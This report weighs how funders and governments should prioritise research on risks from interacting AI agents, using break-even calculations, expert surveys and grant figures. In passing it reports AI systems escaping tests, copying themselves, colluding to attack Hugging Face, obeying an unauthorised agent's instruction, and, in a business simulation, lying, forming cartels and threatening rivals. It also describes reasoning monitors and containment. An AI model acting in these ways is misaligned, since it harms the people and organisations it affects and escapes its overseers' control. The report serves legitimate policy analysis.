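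The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same result whether the funder combines the opinions before or after new evidence arrives. If Daniel and Ruth both use a likelihood ratio of 5, it comes to 37 per cent either way. The simple average comes to 57 per cent if the funder combines first and 43 per cent if Daniel and Ruth update first. This mismatch disappears if the funder also gives Ruth more weight after the break-in for having thought it more likely than Daniel did.

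Forecasters have not settled how to average differing estimates. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an analysis that combined many people's estimates, one reader thought it far too confident in the geometric mean. The reply defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for simple averages. The simple average seems better for the dispute over AI agents, because the two camps expect AI to develop differently and one of them may be wrong. But the separate estimates should appear next to the average, because a funder who sees only "21 per cent" will not learn that hardly anyone believes that figure.

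Agreement among experts would not remove the uncertainty either. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

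## How a disputed probability should affect research priorities

A funder deciding whether to pay for a research programme needs to know only whether a catastrophe is likely enough to make the programme worth its cost, not exactly how likely it is. Two people can therefore disagree about the probability and still agree that the programme should be funded.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that interacting agents have a probability p of causing a loss L within five years, and that a programme costing C would remove a share r of that risk. The programme then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost if that amount exceeds C, so the break-even probability is

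p* = C / (r × L)

Take a loss of $100 billion and a programme that costs $50 million and removes 1 per cent of the risk, so that a probability of 40 per cent would fall to 39.6. It breaks even at

50 million / (0.01 × 100 billion) = 5 per cent

A $10 million programme with the same effect breaks even at 1 per cent.

After the July break-in, Daniel, who blames careless engineering, puts the probability at 3 per cent, and Ruth puts it at 77. The $50 million programme would prevent $30 million in expected losses by Daniel's estimate and $770 million by Ruth's, so they disagree about whether it is worth funding. Both should support the $10 million programme, which even Daniel expects to pay for itself three times over. Their dispute matters only for programmes that break even at a probability between 3 and 77 per cent.

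A funder who trusts the researchers equally doesn't need to decide how to average their estimates. The simple average is 40 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 24 per cent, both far above 5 per cent.

The share r matters as much as p, but people argue about it much less. If each programme removed only 0.1 per cent of the risk, the break-even probabilities would rise to 50 and 10 per cent, and Daniel would reject both programmes. At 0.01 per cent, the $50 million programme would need a probability of 500 per cent to break even, which is impossible, so nobody should fund it. The Delphi study did not measure how easy each risk would be to reduce. Its estimates with precautions reflect everything governments and companies might reasonably do, but it does not state what those precautions would cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a catastrophic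 risk nobody can mitigate may call for a different response, such as restricting deployment.

A programme could also have a negative r, in which case no value of p would justify it. For example, teaching agents to cooperate might mainly help them collude.

### Other uses of the money

A programme that passes this test is better than nothing, but another programme may be better. If each dollar spent elsewhere would prevent four dollars of losses, both break-even points quadruple, to 20 and 4 per cent, and Daniel should reject both programmes.

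Society also cannot test each catastrophe separately and pay to prevent every one that passes, according to *Catastrophes are complicated* (2015), a blog post about work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck. Every large prevention effort leaves people with less to spend, and every catastrophe that happens leaves them poorer, so the decisions have to be made together. A $10 million grant is too small for this to matter, but it may matter for a national programme.

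For spending on that scale, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, offers a rough calculation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI over two decades, and assumes that raising spending by 1 per cent would lower that risk by 0.01 per cent of its value. The amount worth spending, relative to consumption, is then

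0.01 × 1 per cent × 180 = 1.8 per cent

The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration forecast a probability of 0.12 per cent. With that figure, Jones's calculation still supports spending about 0.2 per cent of GDP, or more than $60 billion a year in the United States. The forecast covered a longer period than the calculation and AI in general, so it does not justify spending $60 billion on interacting agents. But the result shows that a low probability alone doesn't imply a low budget. The calculation is weak because it assumes how effective the spending would be, and Jones has no measurement of this. In his fuller model, where each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the best budget can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

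Funders often compare causes by scale (how much harm is at stake), tractability (how much of it further work would remove) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). In the break-even formula, scale is p × L and tractability is r. Neglectedness affects r, because the first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggests in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. An extra $10 million would then achieve about eight times as much in a field that has received $20 million as in one that has received $200 million, because ln(30/20) is 0.41 and ln(210/200) is 0.05. The break-even probability for the smaller field would be about one-eighth as high. But a field can be small because capable people looked at it and found little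 they could do.

### Research takes time

Research helps only if someone can use the results before the harm occurs. Suppose Daniel's and Ruth's probabilities are spread evenly over the five years, and a programme needs three years to produce something companies can use. The programme can then affect only the last two years, so the relevant probabilities fall to about 1.2 per cent for Daniel and 31 per cent for Ruth. If it needs four years, they fall to about 0.6 and 15 per cent, and Daniel should no longer support the $10 million programme unless he also counts harm after the fifth year.

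People who worry mainly about the coming months should give slow research low priority. If Amodei is right that a swarm could seize the internet within six to twelve months, a three-year project on the theory of cooperation would come too late to prevent it. Isolating test environments would be a better use of the money. The case for basic theory is stronger if serious harm is fifteen years away.

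The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people predict the distant future poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he also gives reasons to start early. Some research has to happen in stages, and adding people at the last minute does not make up for starting late. Early work can also attract more researchers or steer a field away from a mistake.

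When Ord wrote, surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Researchers can now study the agents that worry them, so nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, is a weaker reason to wait than it was.

Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on the choice. He compared work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that:

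value of early-scenario work / value of late-scenario work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × resource ratio

The relevance ratio accounts for how much better people can judge what will be useful in the near future. The resource ratio accounts for how much more work the later problem will eventually receive. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the probability of the early scenario relative to the later one, 1.5 for the relevance ratio and 10 for the resource ratio. These multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

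Someone as sceptical as Daniel could use the same reasoning to support work on near-term harm, since nobody will be able to do that work later. But the result varies widely, from 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio to 153 with the highest. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work in future, the median estimates favour the later scenario by about half. Forecasts of danger within months also carry a risk that Cotton-Barratt warns about. If a field seems too sure that danger is close and nothing happens on schedule, it may look silly and then find it harder to get attention for later risks.

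The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* likewise favours spending more now on the safety of artificial general intelligence. It names the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role. Another drawback of waiting is that money funders plan to spend later may disappear, as the bankruptcy of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022 illustrates.

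### Paying to settle the dispute

Some research is valuable because it would show which other programmes to fund. Suppose a funder thinks Daniel and Ruth are equally likely to be right, and is considering a programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk. If a study could show who is right before the funder decides, the study's value depends on the programme's price.

| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | Decision without the study | Most the study is worth |
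|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | Fund | Nothing |
| $50 million | 5% | Fund | $10 million |
| $500 million | 50% | Reject | $135 million |

The $10 million programme is worth funding whoever is right, so the study could not change that decision. For the $50 million programme, the study has an even chance of preventing a $20 million mistake. The $500 million programme looks too expensive at the funder's average probability of 40 per cent. But if Ruth is right, it is worth $270 million more than it costs, and there is an even chance that the study would show this.

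These are upper limits, because no study will reveal the true probability. A finding that raised the funder's estimate only from 40 to 45 per cent would change none of the three decisions, so by this standard it would be worth nothing.

Researchers should look for questions whose answers would change a large decision, such as how often agents with incompatible instructions work on the same system, or how much of the risk a given safeguard removes. A funder may learn more by measuring how much risk one safeguard removes than by holding another discussion about the disputed probability.

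Narayanan and Kapoor also want more of this research, even though they reject cost-benefit calculations based on AI risk probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover. They call research funding an area where compromise is healthy, because a funder can support research on both camps' questions.

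More data will not settle every question. For example, the Delphi experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing infrastructure should be responsible for multi-agent risks, and the answer depends on one's view of causation and legal liability.

### Waiting for evidence

A common objection to acting now is that nobody yet knows whether the harm is real. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

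People who ask for more evidence usually have costly regulation in mind. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. That year 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. A research grant commits a government to very little and is one way to get that evidence.

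Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, apply the same distinction to regulation. They separate rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but they consider it a reason to introduce process rules, because governments cannot learn about risks that companies are free to keep to themselves. Incident reports could also help supply the incident rate that researchers now lack.

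Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is a later example. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39 per cent of the time.

Critics could reply that reporting rules tend to lead to more burdensome ones. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens, but say that lawmakers would still have to be persuaded by what the reports contained. Their view that the burden of reporting rules is practically negligible is less convincing. Registering a model takes little effort, but a serious outside assessment of every leading system would take skilled people away from other safety work.

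Funders and governments can also agree on a response before they agree on the probability, by deciding in advance which finding will trigger which measure. Suppose a $500 million defence programme will start only if evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 1 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. The programme's expected cost is then $5 million by the sceptic's estimate and $125 million by the concerned participant's, so people who doubt the programme is needed also expect to spend less on it.

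The plan works only if someone notices the trigger in time. OpenAI had warnings from late May but still took days to find the July intrusion. If the defence takes three years to build, even a prompt warning may come too late.

### Distraction from present harms

Other critics accept that future harm is possible but think that talking about it distracts from what AI is doing now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why people should not care about both.

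Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious each would be.

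The existential stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

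In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop worrying about present harms.

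Funders cannot spend the same dollar on two risks, although readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to current harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside the discussion of existential risk. That is reassuring, although attention to current harms might have grown faster if it had not had to compete with existential risk.

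A familiar objection to funding this research is that the money could be used elsewhere, and the strength of that objection depends on the project. A study of whether pricing software overcharges customers addresses a present harm and also tests a prediction about future agents. A mathematical model of conflict between superhuman systems addresses no present harm, so its value for understanding future systems has to justify its cost alone.

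### Whether better agents will solve the problem

An optimist might argue that if capable agents serve their owners well, they will learn to cooperate without help from today's researchers. The truces between Mythos 5 agents are some evidence for this.

Research on conflict between advanced agents makes a difference only if three conditions hold:

- No single AI system gains control so quickly that there are no comparable agents left for it to deal with.
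- Developers learn to align individual agents well enough that those agents' goals are not the main danger.
- Capable agents do not solve their coordination problems automatically.

One advocate of large experiments with many agents puts the probability of the third condition at 65 per cent. That is a personal judgement, but it shows that even a supporter of this research thinks agents might well manage without it.

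The conditions can change the decision about a grant. Suppose the first has a probability of 70 per cent and the second 50 per cent (both invented), and all three are independent. The probability that all three hold is then about 23 per cent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.65). If the programme achieves nothing unless they all hold, and the harm is equally likely whether or not they do, the $50 million programme breaks even at 22 per cent instead of 5, and the $10 million programme at 4.4 per cent instead of 1. Daniel should now reject both. However, the calculation would count the conditions twice if his 3 per cent referred only to conflict between well-aligned agents, because that harm requires such agents to exist and fail to cooperate.

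The Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* observes that individually safe agents are not necessarily safe together. Even very capable agents might need something they cannot set up themselves, such as a trusted way to check who another agent works for. People could build such a system in advance.

The optimist's argument also leaves out collusion, where the problem is that agents cooperate well, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Research on detecting and breaking up colluding groups doesn't depend on the second condition, since it matters most when alignment has failed. If companies are already running large numbers of less capable models, it also doesn't help in the meantime that later ones might be wiser.

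The most useful experiments would probably involve many agents over long periods, and they carry a risk that the formula leaves out. Access to the real internet makes an experiment more realistic but also lets the agents do real damage, as OpenAI discovered.

### Why some researchers prefer resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour investment in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand shocks and limit the damage. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part today.

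Narayanan and Kapoor distrust AI risk probabilities, so they look for measures that would remain useful if their own view of AI is wrong. They think that even the direction of some policies' effects is uncertain. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligent system, but it would also leave many organisations dependent on the same models, so that one flaw could affect them all, as with the ten pumps.

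The break-even formula can show when a measure meets that standard. Let B be the benefit it brings even if interacting agents never cause a catastrophe. Then

p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

Suppose a $50 million programme helps hospitals find and fix flaws in their software, removes 1 per cent of the $100 billion risk, and also prevents $35 million in losses from ordinary cyberattacks (an invented figure). Its break-even probability falls from 5 to 1.5 per cent, so both Daniel and Ruth should support it. If it prevented $50 million in ordinary losses, it would be worth funding at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures that help in every scenario "no regret" policies, but whether a particular measure qualifies depends on the size of its ordinary benefit, B, which someone has to estimate.

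In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, for example, that governments could pay experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that society dealt with earlier computer worms through better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time.

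Ruth could support most of this and still find it insufficient. Better hospital defenses would reduce the damage from many attacks but might do little against a group of agents that keeps finding new flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access to models would give defenders a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. If Ruth expects the harm within a year or two, those months may matter a lot to her, especially if defenders use them well.

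The two views lead to different conclusions about some resilience measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more competition between AI developers, including through open releases of models. If AI remains an ordinary technology, more variety should make shared failures rarer and give defenders better tools. But a model can't be recalled once it has been openly released, which would make such releases riskier if agents became able to escape and copy themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course.

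Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected it partly because it needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies quickly. Thousands of hospitals, for example, cannot replace their software in six months. That delay matters little to Daniel, who expects any serious harm to come late, but Ruth would need to start with whatever defenders can put in place fastest.

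## How funders, companies and governments have set priorities

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity behind *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, chooses research by importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are close to the terms of the break-even test, but it doesn't quantify them in its published criteria. It also looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, so it can fund this research without believing that serious harm is near-term.

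### What 53 experts would fund

In *Expert Survey* (May 2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security. They invited 515 people, many of them lead authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part.

For each area they knew, participants said on a scale of 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Three multi-agent areas came near the top:

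| Research area | Rank | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and measures for groups of agents | 7th | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| Security of systems with several agents | 8th | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Safety and unexpected abilities of interacting agents | 11th | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |

With so few raters, one person can move an area several places. If one of the seven had scored the tractability of multi-agent evaluations a point lower, the area would have dropped from 7th to 10th, and two such changes would have put it 14th. The first-place area, forecasting the new abilities that appear as models grow, had only three ratings for importance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend reading the results as a rough indication of direction. They also say they listed only areas averaging at least 4 on both scales, but the 11th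 area doesn't meet that threshold.

The raters mostly judged their own fields, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales. The multi-agent scores therefore show that specialists in this subject are at least as keen on it as other specialists are on theirs, but not that experts in general would rank it seventh. The scores also don't measure r, the share of the risk that a programme removes. A 5 for tractability means strong agreement that progress would be measurable, but measurable progress may not make anyone much safer.

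The Delphi experts had been more worried about several other risks than about multi-agent ones. The two results are compatible, because $10 million can achieve more when spent on a smaller risk than on a larger one.

Containment scored lower than multi-agent research, although containment failed in the July 2026 attack. Participants rated isolated computing environments 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. They rated preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's systems 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that small funders pay for test environments with many agents, and that larger programmes take on infrastructure security over two to five years. This division of labour is sensible in light of the attack, but it left infrastructure security, the more urgent work, to the larger programmes.

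Official documents are less useful to governments and other funders deciding what to fund first. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda from a 2025 conference, and the first *International AI Safety Report* both describe what researchers might study, but neither is meant to rank research directions, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

### Money for research on interacting agents

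The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. It spent £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Its grants to institutions fell from £1.80 million to £750,000. Lack of income does not explain the fall, since the foundation took in £2.37 million in 2024. Many of its grants run for more than a year, so spending at a charity of this size can vary from year to year without any change of plan.

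Individual grants are modest. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave New York University $150,974 to study how agents can adapt quickly to new partners, and gave the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 to study whether training can give agents goals such as spite. Because an agent that understands others better can also deceive and threaten them better, the foundation wants to support skills that help with cooperation more than with deception and threats.

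In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the foundation joined a larger effort. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, together with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The money is for four kinds of work:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces
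- the science of how groups of agents behave and fail
- systems that let agents establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents in use

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets a limit of $1 million per project, so it could fund at least ten projects. The funders expect market forces to solve only some of the problems. This puts them between the optimists, who think capable agents will learn to cooperate unaided, and the people who expect them not to.

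The call spreads $10 million over four areas, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to imagine that sum for each area. The cheaper programme in the break-even example also cost $10 million, and even Daniel supported it. But that result depended on the programme removing 1 per cent of the risk, and the funders' announcements include no estimate of how much risk their funding would remove.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with one another while respecting their users' wishes. Grants range from £100,000 to £3 million. A further £8 million is for prizes in an "Arena", a site in Britain where agents will run small businesses, trade and operate machines while hostile teams look for weaknesses. In February ARIA expected the Arena to be live by the fourth quarter, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now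 gives the date as early 2027.

Only part of ARIA's programme is safety research in the usual sense. ARIA will score agents on usefulness as well as security, and it counts adoption by industry as a success. The programme could make each interaction between agents safer while greatly increasing the number of interactions. Someone who thinks slow adoption is the main protection against price collusion or cascading failures might not want every part of it to succeed.

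Funding for other safety research offers some comparison. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy granted $25 million for tests of how well agents do realistic tasks and opened a $40 million call covering 21 areas of safety research, or about $1.9 million per area. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the value of the joint call. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security is harder to compare, because the institute awards $4.5 to $5.5 million a year in total and does not say how much of that goes to this subject.

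Excluding ARIA's programme, dedicated grants for research on interacting agents look small compared with grants for AI safety as a whole. These sums don't include what AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute spend on their own staff and computers, which could easily exceed all the grants combined.

### The letter from AI company employees

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The number of signers later reached nearly 1,400.

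Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify that every company complies. They were not yet asking any company to slow down. Their stated reason was that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. Verification matters because restraint lasts only if each company can quickly see when another abandons it.

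The attack clearly helped the letter get attention, but the signers single out a different risk, that AI systems will design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. A slower pace would also give researchers more time to study interacting agents, but signing the letter did not amount to asking for that research.

Signing the letter also required little sacrifice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some investors saw the letter as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would protect their position, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Platformer also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, saying that "no lab has a robust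 solution" to these problems. A company gains nothing obvious when its staff admit this in public, so Perez's statement is better evidence of real worry than the letter.

### METR's terms for an outside investigation

On the day the letter appeared, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against human intentions, and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such cases in May with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The 44 cases include many kinds of misbehaviour, so they are not a count of failures between agents.

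METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also train versions of the model without parts of the data, to see which parts caused the model's behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter first investigations to establish basic facts.

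The investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt was of the shorter kind. According to METR's summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), it did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so its findings do not show whether those remedies will work. OpenAI gave outside investigators access although no US rule required it to. But a company can also refuse such access, and the cases in which it would refuse may be the worst ones.

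### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the new safeguards would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. If one of those parts cost $50 million (an invented figure), the safeguards would add $10 million, as much as the entire joint call.

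Much of that computing runs software that reads agents' written reasoning as they work. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the run. This would be a large improvement on July if staff follow the rule, but in June they let a run continue after an alert.

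It is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. On 26 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra as reasons. It might have made many of the same changes without the attack, though probably later.

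Most of the changes would help just as much against one agent acting alone. To address interaction specifically, OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. This is the mistake made by the agent that took a stranger's "GO" as permission. OpenAI also plans to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, which would remove one of the main reasons the July agents went looking for each other.

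Training AI agents to distrust other agents could backfire. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how Claude behaved after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. In a simulated business contest called Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Because both were removed at once, the cause is uncertain, but a remedy for collusion might well make conflict worse, and tests on single agents would be unlikely to reveal this.

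Anderson also looked at system cards, the documents in which companies report how they tested a new model. In August 2026 he found almost no tests of agents in groups, apart from the business contest and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anderson works for a funder of such research and has an interest in finding a gap, but anyone can check the cards. They are a better guide to a company's priorities than its statements, because a test takes staff time that the company could have used for something else.

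### What governments have done

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models by fining them up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A company with sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, far more than anyone has offered for research on interacting agents.

So far the Commission has only requested information. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it was still assessing the replies.

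A formal investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission lost that argument, Europe's main AI law would not cover agents that a company has built but not yet released, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

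The Commission is asking about escapes and break-ins, and how the agents influenced one another is at most a side issue. A fine would still give companies a strong reason to isolate their tests, which would stop agents from reaching a shared message board and organising there. But it would do little about agents that interact legitimately, such as those of competing shops.

In the United States, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which creates no duties. The federal government had already acted more forcefully. Nolan reports that, before the letter appeared, export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.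 Those decisions were based on what each model could do alone, rather than on how agents interact.

### Whether money has followed

Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation into the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, so OpenAI may have spent more on finding out what its agents did than the joint call offers for studying groups of agents in general. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences against cyberattacks in general, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

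It is much less clear that funders have moved money towards interacting agents. ARIA announced its programme in February, and the joint call dates from June. METR's $71 million includes money for investigating incidents, but METR raised it over the six months to 14 August, and OpenAI's role in the attack was public for less than four weeks of that period. Interest among young researchers was also rising beforehand. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, up 35 per cent from the year before, and the deadline was in November 2025.

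These figures cannot rule out a shift either, because grants take months to award and longer to appear in accounts. Applications to the joint call closed on 8 August, which gave researchers 18 days to revise their proposals in response to the attack, but the funders had set the total budget in June. A second call with a larger budget would be clearer evidence of a shift. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 accounts, which would show whether its own spending rose, are not due until October 2027.
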